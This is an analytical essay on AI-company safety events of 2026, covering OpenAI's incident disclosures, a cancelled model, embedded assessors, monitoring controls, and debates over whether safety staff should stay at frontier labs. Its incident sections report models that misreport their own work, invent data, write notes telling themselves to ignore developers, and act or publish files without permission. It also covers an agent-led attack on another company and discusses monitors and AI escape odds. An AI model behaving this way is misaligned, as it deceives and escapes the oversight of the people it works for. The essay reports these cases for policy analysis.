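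Public pressure is a more likely cause of the second pause than of the first. In August, Jacob Coxon had not yet resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Siddiqui recounts that by 11 September, former researchers' warnings had spread widely and Sam Altman had used an all-staff meeting to raise the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI might well have paused over the new security failure anyway, but it would have been hard to carry on as usual then.

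### Six more incidents

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour by its models (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI found one model trying to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data during training. Another could not find the company earnings it had been asked for, so it made them up. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote notes for its own later use that included directions to ignore developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In other cases, models put files on public websites without asking the user, or passed messages between training runs that should have been separate.

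The oldest of these incidents happened the previous October, so the public learned of it about eleven months late. OpenAI announced a procedure to make future reports faster. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. The third track, for larger investigations, takes longer.

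Fried and Sabin write that the slow track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. The two short deadlines therefore probably wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. The deadlines are also hard to enforce from outside, because only the company knows when somebody first flagged a case and why it chose a particular track.

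OpenAI staff who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them. This gives safety staff a right they can cite, but it sends the dispute to the people with the most to lose from bad publicity rather than to an independent unit of the kind INSAG recommended.

The timing suggests that the accident, more than the outcry in September, led to this procedure. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company had announced "last week" that it was developing a framework for reporting such incidents. That announcement came before Coxon resigned on 7 September. The outcry may still have affected how much OpenAI disclosed and how soon.

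Fried and Sabin report that, according to many security experts, basic security controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, saying that models had improved faster than the company expected but that there were also "things internally that we can change and improve". Acknowledging internal problems is more useful than blaming the models alone, because a company can work on those problems before anyone has solved alignment.

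### Safety cases and the cancelled model

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and the investigation of misbehaviour.

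OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before. That is honest, but safety staff can't easily hold executives to an aspiration. Wasil and colleagues wanted a regulator to judge safety cases, but here OpenAI both writes and judges them.

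The same day, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex after its own researchers raised concerns. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

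The stopped launch is the best evidence in this episode that safety staff had influence. Critics of OpenAI's reorganisations had argued that staff who answer to the head of research would struggle to stop a launch. Jain was part of that arrangement, yet this launch was stopped. One case doesn't show how often researchers object and are overruled, and OpenAI has no reason to announce those occasions.

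Holding this model back also made some commercial sense. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or does things they never asked for, so a manager who cared only about profit might have done the same. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the model and turning to the safety of later ones. Either way, the wait for a new model was short, because OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, when the research group Epoch AI published test results for it. The company lost several weeks of sales and a model it had paid to train, but kept its place among the leading developers.

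The announcement is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because Jain described specific faults. The timing was very good for a company seeking credit, as it came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers and a meeting of AI executives with President Trump in Washington. But developers at the conference might have expected news of the model, and OpenAI would have had to explain its absence.

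### Assessors with limited access

Anthropic had pledged in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Altman matched the pledge on 12 September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations OpenAI chose.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will send six people for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*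 that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

None of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

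That last rule could defeat much of the purpose. Six contractors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant worked beside its operators, which is how they learned that operators slept on duty. Assessors who rely on documents and test results alone learn only what the company has already recorded. Von Arx points out that employees help outsiders find what they have missed, but an employee with a worrying story may not want OpenAI to know who told it.

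OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also has reason to be cautious, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible way to steal it, though Altman presumably knew that when he made the promise.

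The rules on publication differ too. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

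Transluce's contract contains a more serious restriction, a ban on publishing anything about internal-only models. An internal-only prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, so if Transluce found a similar danger in another such model, its public report could not mention it. Transluce's staff take no payment and will spend six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. They can read the reasoning the models write out while working.

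The full findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can complain to that committee about its access. Altman was an original member of the committee but left it in 2024. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to see how much access the company gave, even where they cannot see the evidence.

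Outside pressure visibly affected OpenAI, though much of it came from a competitor. Mowshowitz describes Altman's September pledge as a response to Anthropic's, which is how Amodei's "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. OpenAI now presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing capable partners, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

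OpenAI had prepared for outside review well before November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September the company published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for findings about poor management, which attackers can't exploit in the same way.

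### The controls of November

OpenAI's account of 18 November divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

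The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and the August alarm system first gives staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The July attack went on for six days because nobody at the company knew about it. Better detection therefore matters much more than a faster switch, but it is also the hardest thing for an outsider to verify from a written account. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to test the monitoring further, which could provide some evidence.

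These controls make research less convenient, since engineers can no longer let a model look something up while it trains. They are a substantive concession, though OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to adopt them, because agents that had run commands on its research computers threatened the company as well as everyone else.

### Robinson and the case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* at the start of October. Robinson argued that a company that learns by trial and error will inevitably fail sometimes, and that its failures grow as its models become more capable. Robinson described former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, but said the company was rushing between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Constantin,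 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

If one launch in twenty goes badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad failure in twenty launches is about 64 per cent. While the models are weak, the company can apologise and repair the damage. If the same rate continues once models can attack power grids or hospitals, the next failure may be one that nobody can repair. As models become more capable, the company therefore has to keep lowering its failure rate to stop the danger from growing.

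Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the nuclear industry's slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote. Some experts thought that ordinary security controls would have prevented many of the incidents, which makes this claim more believable. OpenAI could have borrowed those controls from other industries before an accident happened.

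OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are relevant, but OpenAI adopted most of them after its agents had broken into another company, so they do little to answer someone who objects to learning from failures.

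OpenAI's earlier writing supports a better defence. When it built GPT-2 in 2019, it held back the full model for months for fear of misuse. By 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, it had come to expect AI to improve in a series of steps rather than one sudden leap. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the present one. Millions of users find faults that no test team would think of, while the models are still weak enough for the faults to be survivable. Schools, banks and legislators also get time to adapt. A company that kept its models secret for years and then released a very strong one would shock the world more and have less experience to draw on.

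Frontier models also help defenders. Lehane cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which people can use these models to repair critical systems before strong hacking tools become common. Holding back every new model would use up some of that time. The nuclear industry learned a great deal from accidents such as Three Mile Island.

This defence is strongest for products that people can see and correct, and weakest for the July attack. The prototype that led the attack was never going to be released, so gradual release could not have limited the harm. As more of the danger comes from models in training or in use by a company's own staff, lessons from public use come too late. Learning gradually also requires each model to be only a small step beyond the last, and OpenAI says that models have improved faster than it expected.

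Competition adds another difficulty. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* argues that companies will take people out of the loop as soon as those people stop contributing to the work. Gradual release teaches less when hardly anyone is watching the results. OpenAI's own guidelines on safety cases move partway towards Robinson's position, because they ask for an argument that a training run is safe before it continues.

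### Dismissals and the willingness to report

OpenAI has also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. A company that trains dangerous models has good reason to punish some leaks. Details of a model's design or security can help thieves, and no company would accept embedded assessors if confidential material routinely leaked.

The effect on other staff depends on what they think the company was punishing. Reason's just culture requires a line between recklessness and honest error that everyone understands. Staff need an equally clear line between giving away secrets and warning somebody about a danger. If the facts of a case stay private, colleagues have to guess where that line is, and the careful ones may then not warn anyone, including the outside assessors OpenAI has just invited in.

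OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by stating in advance which outsiders an employee may approach about a danger, and by having someone independent of its managers review dismissals of safety staff. Under the September procedure, an employee whose warning is rejected can appeal only to people inside the company.

### Who decides whether a model is safe

OpenAI made a good decision when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but some critics still object to leaving such decisions to the company. OpenAI earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so it will tend to judge its models too generously when the evidence is unclear.

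OpenAI also writes its own safety framework. It set out to revise the framework in August, just as Astra seemed to be approaching the top level for hacking. It had a good reason, since the old rules had not prevented the attack. Readers can compare the old wording with the new, but they cannot easily tell whether the company applied either version correctly to a particular model.

There are good arguments for leaving the decision with OpenAI. Its researchers know the model best and can act within days. An outside authority may also make mistakes, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it let the Davis-Besse plant postpone an inspection. An agency might also refuse too often if it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products.

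These arguments support giving the company a veto over its own launches, but not the only veto. American nuclear operators can shut down a reactor whenever they like, but after a serious failure, such as the one at Peach Bottom, they have needed the regulator's permission to restart. A similar rule for AI would not affect decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would add a second check on launches that a company wants to proceed with.

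OpenAI accepts part of the objection. Lehane writes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and asks Congress for mandatory requirements, including common tests and independent assessment. He does not ask for a regulator that would have to approve launches. In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. This moved OpenAI toward what critics wanted, but it gave up little by endorsing the bills because the legislature had already passed all four.

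On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The pauses and the cancellation of the model came before the lawsuit, so it cannot explain them. OpenAI announced the embedded assessors on the same day as the lawsuit, but the lawsuit did not prompt that agreement either, because Transluce's account of it was dated 13 November.

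The main value of the state's lawsuit may be the evidence it brings out. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, which could establish what OpenAI's leaders knew before July and whether safety staff had warned them. The incidents that OpenAI voluntarily disclosed in September may also help the state's case, since some of them happened months before the attack. But if voluntary disclosure mainly helps plaintiffs, other companies will disclose less unless a law requires all of them to report.

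On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all developers share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how to pass it.

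The proposal appeared hours after Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, drily implies that Altman is in a position to do something about it. OpenAI answers that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to the others. That is a fair description of the problem, and OpenAI had just lost some ground itself by pausing, but every frontier company can give the same reason for waiting until the others hold back.

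OpenAI had already taken one step towards shared limits. Eight days earlier, it had published the record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. It wants to use perplexity with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Competitors and the public can use such figures to learn how quickly OpenAI is advancing. METR, for example, used them to calculate that the loss, a closely related measure, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

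## Yoshua Bengio's call for safety staff to leave AI companies

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns about the model. Ten days later, the online publication Transformer ran Yoshua Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), in which he asks people like those researchers to resign. Bengio, a Montreal-based pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, addressed the letter to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He challenges a common belief among people who worry about AI that a company becomes safer when more of them work there.

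### Bengio's argument

Bengio claims that no company is prepared to build very powerful AI safely, and that neither the United States nor China is prepared to either. A week earlier, he had briefed the UN Security Council on the recent AI incidents, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given speeches there much like his own. Yet he thinks the chief executives act as if they have no choice but to race. He rejects their usual arguments that China must not build such AI first and that only their own company would use it morally. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to.

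Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is "not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race", because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concludes that safety staff should move to understaffed organisations that don't answer to shareholders.

The letter is gentler than its title. Bengio says he is not judging those who stay, and he acknowledges that they have real reasons to do so, above all access to "vastly more information and resources than the public". He asks them to reflect honestly and offers his own career as a warning. For a long time he played down his colleagues' fears because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he changed course only after ChatGPT came out. Shaya Zarkesh had described the same bias among staff at Anthropic.

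Competition favours the safety work that helps a company sell its models. Executives can overrule a safety test that would delay a launch, but they welcome safety work that improves the product, which may then reach customers sooner. For instance, a researcher who fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own work would have made the model safer and put it back on the launch schedule.

That is a good reason to doubt that safety staff can slow the race, but a weaker reason to think they achieve nothing. Much of their work is meant to make each model less dangerous, which they can do even if the race doesn't slow. Someone as pessimistic about regulation as Bengio might even value this work more, because companies will keep releasing models whether or not they are safe.

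### LawZero and the value of outside work

Bengio stands to gain if people take his advice. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, meaning it won't scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. It launched with about $30 million in funding and about 15 staff, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), and Bengio already wanted to hire many more. By October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. In his letter, Bengio says that LawZero and groups like it still lack time and "people like you".

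The letter states all this openly, and Amodei has at least as much interest in persuading the same people to stay. Whether LawZero can succeed matters more than Bengio's motives. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about 400 times as much as the two governments promised. Critics of LawZero's approach fear that it will arrive too late, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. A few dozen extra researchers would not close that gap. LawZero might instead develop methods for others to use, but somebody inside the companies would have to adopt them.

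Safety staff who leave can work elsewhere, such as at METR, which Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic's safety team. Benton argues that the public won't support limits on AI progress while only the companies can see how fast it is going. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can help win a concession, though they depend on access that the company controls.

In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Raymond Douglas (2026) argues that the AI safety field generally undervalues the "outside game" of applying pressure to AI companies, compared with the "inside game" of building trust with them. Douglas writes that Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that some people apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at a frontier company. Junior researchers also hold back criticism of possible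 employers. Much of this is one observer's impression, but the incentives are plausible. If Douglas is right, an extra person outside the companies would now do more good than one inside.

### The case for staying

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had argued for staying even at a careless company. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) first says that a very careful developer would aim for less than a 1 per cent chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if a model tries quite hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that competition will allow such caution, so he imagines a company in a great hurry, where managers talk about AI risk now and then but only ten employees take seriously the danger of a model working against its developers.

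Shlegeris writes that having these ten is much better than having none, though they have little influence over anyone. In his account, their only leverage is to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safeguards can use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3 per cent, and must not make other people's work harder, or colleagues would remove the safeguards. The ten could collect evidence of danger to show to managers, make it harder for a model to escape, and study how to build models that people can trust. Researchers elsewhere could help by designing safeguards that are simple enough for the ten to install.

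Readers of the post disputed how much the ten could do. One, citing experience at Google, objected that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work, since even getting information means bothering them. The same reader estimated that the ten would probably get 0.3 per cent of the computing power, because they might be 1 per cent of the researchers but would run smaller experiments than their colleagues, on problems the company cared about less. Another pointed out that 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team.

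The reader with experience at Google nevertheless thought that useful safety work was possible on 0.3 per cent, and named one safeguard that a company might keep. This was software that checks the actions of the company's own AI agents afterwards, so nobody has to wait for it. The disagreement is therefore more about how much inconvenience a hurried company will tolerate than about computing power.

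Staff can also warn managers early. OpenAI's researchers found the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra before its launch, and no outsider could have reported them by then without access to the model. Worried staff may also influence the people who train the models just by working beside them. Even a warning that managers ignore leaves a record that a court or regulator can use later.

The best reason for safety staff to stay through years of being ignored is that a crisis can suddenly make leaders listen. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, using an amount of computing power that Shlegeris's ten safety staff could never have asked for beforehand. A company can build such a system quickly only if it already employs people who know its models and have thought about how to monitor them. But this argument can justify staying forever, because someone can always say that the next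 crisis will be decisive.

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, has tried to say when staying makes sense. Its recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is "it's complicated". Such a job is the most useful one some people could take, but other jobs there may be extremely harmful. Koehler (2023), who wrote the review with the 80,000 Hours team, thinks the vast majority of roles, including many outside research, probably speed up AI, but treats some safety roles as exceptions. The organisation revised the review in May 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about the companies (Koehler, 2024).

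A later page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung, who is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both did this work after leaving OpenAI, so these two examples support working at a company for a few years and then leaving at least as well as they support a long career there.

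80,000 Hours also warns that working at an AI company can make it harder to think objectively about the risks, and tells staff to be willing to leave. A researcher could prepare by writing down in advance which events would justify resigning, such as a launch that went ahead over the safety team's objection. Google's error budgets similarly set in advance how unreliable a service can be before new releases stop.

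### Whether a frontier company can afford to listen

A more pessimistic view is that it hardly matters who works at these companies. Only investors and giant technology firms can pay for frontier models, and they want a return. If a company gave up profit for safety, it would lose its funding, then its computing power and best researchers, and a less careful company would take its place. Only companies that maximise profit would therefore stay at the frontier, whatever their founders believed, and their independent boards and safety frameworks would last only until they became expensive.

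Several events fit this view. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire him and his staff, and he soon returned to OpenAI. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training once a pause had become a real prospect. Bengio accepts much of this view. In January he told Fortune (2026) that many company leaders shared his concerns but believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good.

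The argument fits less well with two decisions from the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed training its next model. The argument would predict very little if its defenders explained these decisions as good for business, because almost any careful decision can be called good for business in the long run. A weaker version matches the record better. Frontier companies will accept delays of several weeks, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet accepted one long enough to lose its place among the leaders.

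Bengio's advice is also more persuasive for safety staff who work on policy than for those who build monitoring tools. A company wants its models to follow instructions and resist attack, so it will often pay for technical safety research and use the results. It has much less reason to pay for proposals that would let a regulator overrule it.

If staff cannot change a profit-maximising company by working there, resigning in protest is unlikely to change it either, unless enough of them leave to hurt its business. Most of the good from leaving would then have to come from their next job.

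### An invented example: one researcher and the replacement

When a safety researcher resigns, the company may hire someone else. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped because if they and their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place. A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the question of whether a replacement would be worse.

Suppose a researcher's safeguards would be worth 100 points if the company's leaders adopted them, and nothing otherwise. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the leaders adopt them, the researcher can expect to contribute 20 points by staying. A replacement who is 80 per cent as good would contribute 16, so staying adds only 4 points. If outside work is worth 10 points, the researcher should leave.

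In general, staying adds 100 × (chance that leaders listen) × (1 − replacement's skill). The table shows how likely leaders must be to listen for staying to be as good as leaving. "Never" means leaving is better even if they always listen.

| Replacement's skill, relative to the researcher's | Outside work worth 5 points | Outside work worth 10 points | Outside work worth 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
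| 95% | 100% | Never | Never |
| 80% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Nobody fills the post | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Within these ranges, the answer depends more on the replacement's skill than on the value of outside work. Going from a near-equal replacement to an empty post makes the required chance 20 times smaller, while cutting the value of outside work from 20 points to 5 makes it only 4 times smaller. Leaders' willingness to listen still matters, because if the chance that they will listen is below 5 per cent, leaving is better everywhere in the table. "Skill" here has to include courage, since a brilliant replacement who never objects is worth much less in a dispute over a launch.

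Awkwardly for Bengio's appeal, the case for leaving is strongest at the companies that have hired the most good safety researchers, because they can easily replace one. A commenter on Shlegeris's post who had advised many departing employees took much the same position. The commenter usually argued against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but made an exception for Anthropic, where plenty of others would try to put sensible safeguards in place. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also expresses doubt that one more researcher would improve the odds much at any frontier company, and warns that employees may be unable to take what they discover with them.

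Bengio, however, is addressing all safety staff at once. If most safety researchers left, the company would run short of good applicants, and the replacements might be only 30 per cent as good. With the same 20 per cent chance that leaders listen, staying would then add 14 points, more than the 10 from outside work. Outside jobs would also become less valuable as LawZero, METR and similar groups filled up. Leaving could therefore stop being the right choice once enough people had left.

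The calculation so far assumes that safety work does no harm. Suppose a researcher's work also makes models easier to ship, which does 30 points of harm by speeding up the race. The researcher's expected contribution then falls from 20 points to −10, and the weaker replacement's falls to −8. The researcher would do more harm by staying than the replacement would, and should leave even if the outside work is worth nothing. A weaker replacement is therefore a reason to stay only if safety work reduces the danger by more than speeding up the race increases it.

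### Pacing the Frontier

Staff can also act together without resigning. On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning both technical tools and ways of governing AI. They said intense pressure from competitors and other countries would keep any company from slowing down alone.

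The statement's signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it.

On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI employees, 191 from Google employees and 62 from Meta employees. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest, also signed, as did Saachi Jain, who later helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. By September the total had passed 1,300.

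Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement between bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. The agreement is good evidence of what people in the industry believe, but poor evidence that they were willing to give anything up, because the statement made no demand on their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have thought signing was risky even though their employers supported the statement.

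Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" that no one was willing to leave on their own.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to these concerns, while they investigated what their models had done in hacking tests. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models at the same time. The letter probably played at most a small part in these steps, because the incidents alone gave both companies strong reasons to act. In October, Bengio wrote that he still saw no prospect of sufficient government regulation in time.

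Jacob Coxon signed the statement while at Anthropic and resigned about six weeks later. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that a surge of public attention to AI risk began with his resignation and was reinforced by the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. The statement may have made the public more receptive, but Coxon drew far more notice by giving up his job and unvested shares than a thousand signatories who stayed in their jobs. This supports Bengio's position, although such resignations would probably attract less attention if they became common.

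OpenAI's staff had already shown in November 2023 how powerful a collective threat to leave can be. Most of them said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, and the board gave way within days. *Pacing the Frontier* contained no such threat. Safety researchers could promise to resign together if their company broke a specific commitment, which would give its leaders a reason to listen while the researchers were still there. That promise would be harder to keep than the 2023 threat, because the staff were then also protecting the value of their shares.

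## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right of staff to speak

Yoshua Bengio wants safety staff to leave AI companies, but people who leave can warn the public only if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares worth millions of dollars. The company abandoned the practice within about a week of a news report about it. Former employees, campaigners and legislators then sought a broader right to report dangers, but have so far won only parts of it.

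### What departing staff had to sign

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements on the news site Vox, in the same week that the company broke up its Superalignment team. The central passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on 17 May, describes an agreement that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

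Equity is a stake in the company, and it vests when an employee has worked long enough to earn it. Technology workers usually think of vested equity as pay they have already received. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, so the threat of losing vested equity could apply to most of what someone had earned there. The company was also private, so former staff depended on it for chances to sell their equity.

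The secrecy clause kept the practice going because people who signed could not warn colleagues or job applicants, so each departing employee faced the terms alone and with little time to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and was free to talk about the terms as a result.

Sam Altman replied the day after the story appeared, in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity and carried Altman's signature. The signature made his claim of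 ignorance harder to believe, although chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also confirmed that it would not cancel their vested equity.

### Why OpenAI gave way

The timing fits outside pressure very well. The company had used the terms for years, but Altman apologised within a day and the release followed within about a week.

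Altman said OpenAI had already been rewriting the exit documents for about a month, which would mean the work began close to Kokotajlo's refusal in April. An internal challenge may therefore have started the change. But new documents would have helped only people who had not yet left. Altman offered to help those who had already signed only after Vox published the story, and nothing he wrote suggests an earlier plan to release them from their agreements.

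The story also angered OpenAI's current employees, who learned that their own equity was at risk. Most of them had shown six months earlier that they might leave together, so Altman had good reason to reassure them quickly. A grievance about pay, shared by a large and valuable group of employees, puts more pressure on a company than a complaint about distant dangers.

No rival offers a clean comparison for what OpenAI would have done without the scandal. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). That was two months after the scandal, so it looks more like a reaction to it than part of a trend that would have changed OpenAI's terms anyway.

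So the press caused most of this concession, and probably all of the release of former staff from the old terms. OpenAI gave up little, since it dropped a threat that it said it had never carried out and delayed no product. But the effects have lasted. In 2026, David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* accused OpenAI of rushing between launches, which is the kind of criticism that the old terms prohibited.

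### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to commit to four principles. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. The other two were one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. The table compares the letter's requests with OpenAI's position after it revised its policy on staff concerns in January 2026.

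| What the signatories asked for | OpenAI's position by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks | Dropped them from its standard exit terms in May 2024 |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous line since April 2024, run by the company's own compliance team |
| A culture in which staff may criticise the company over risks, to regulators and the public | Staff may go to the authorities without telling OpenAI, but unauthorised leaks to the media are misconduct |
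| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No general promise, though it recognises the limited cases that EU law protects |

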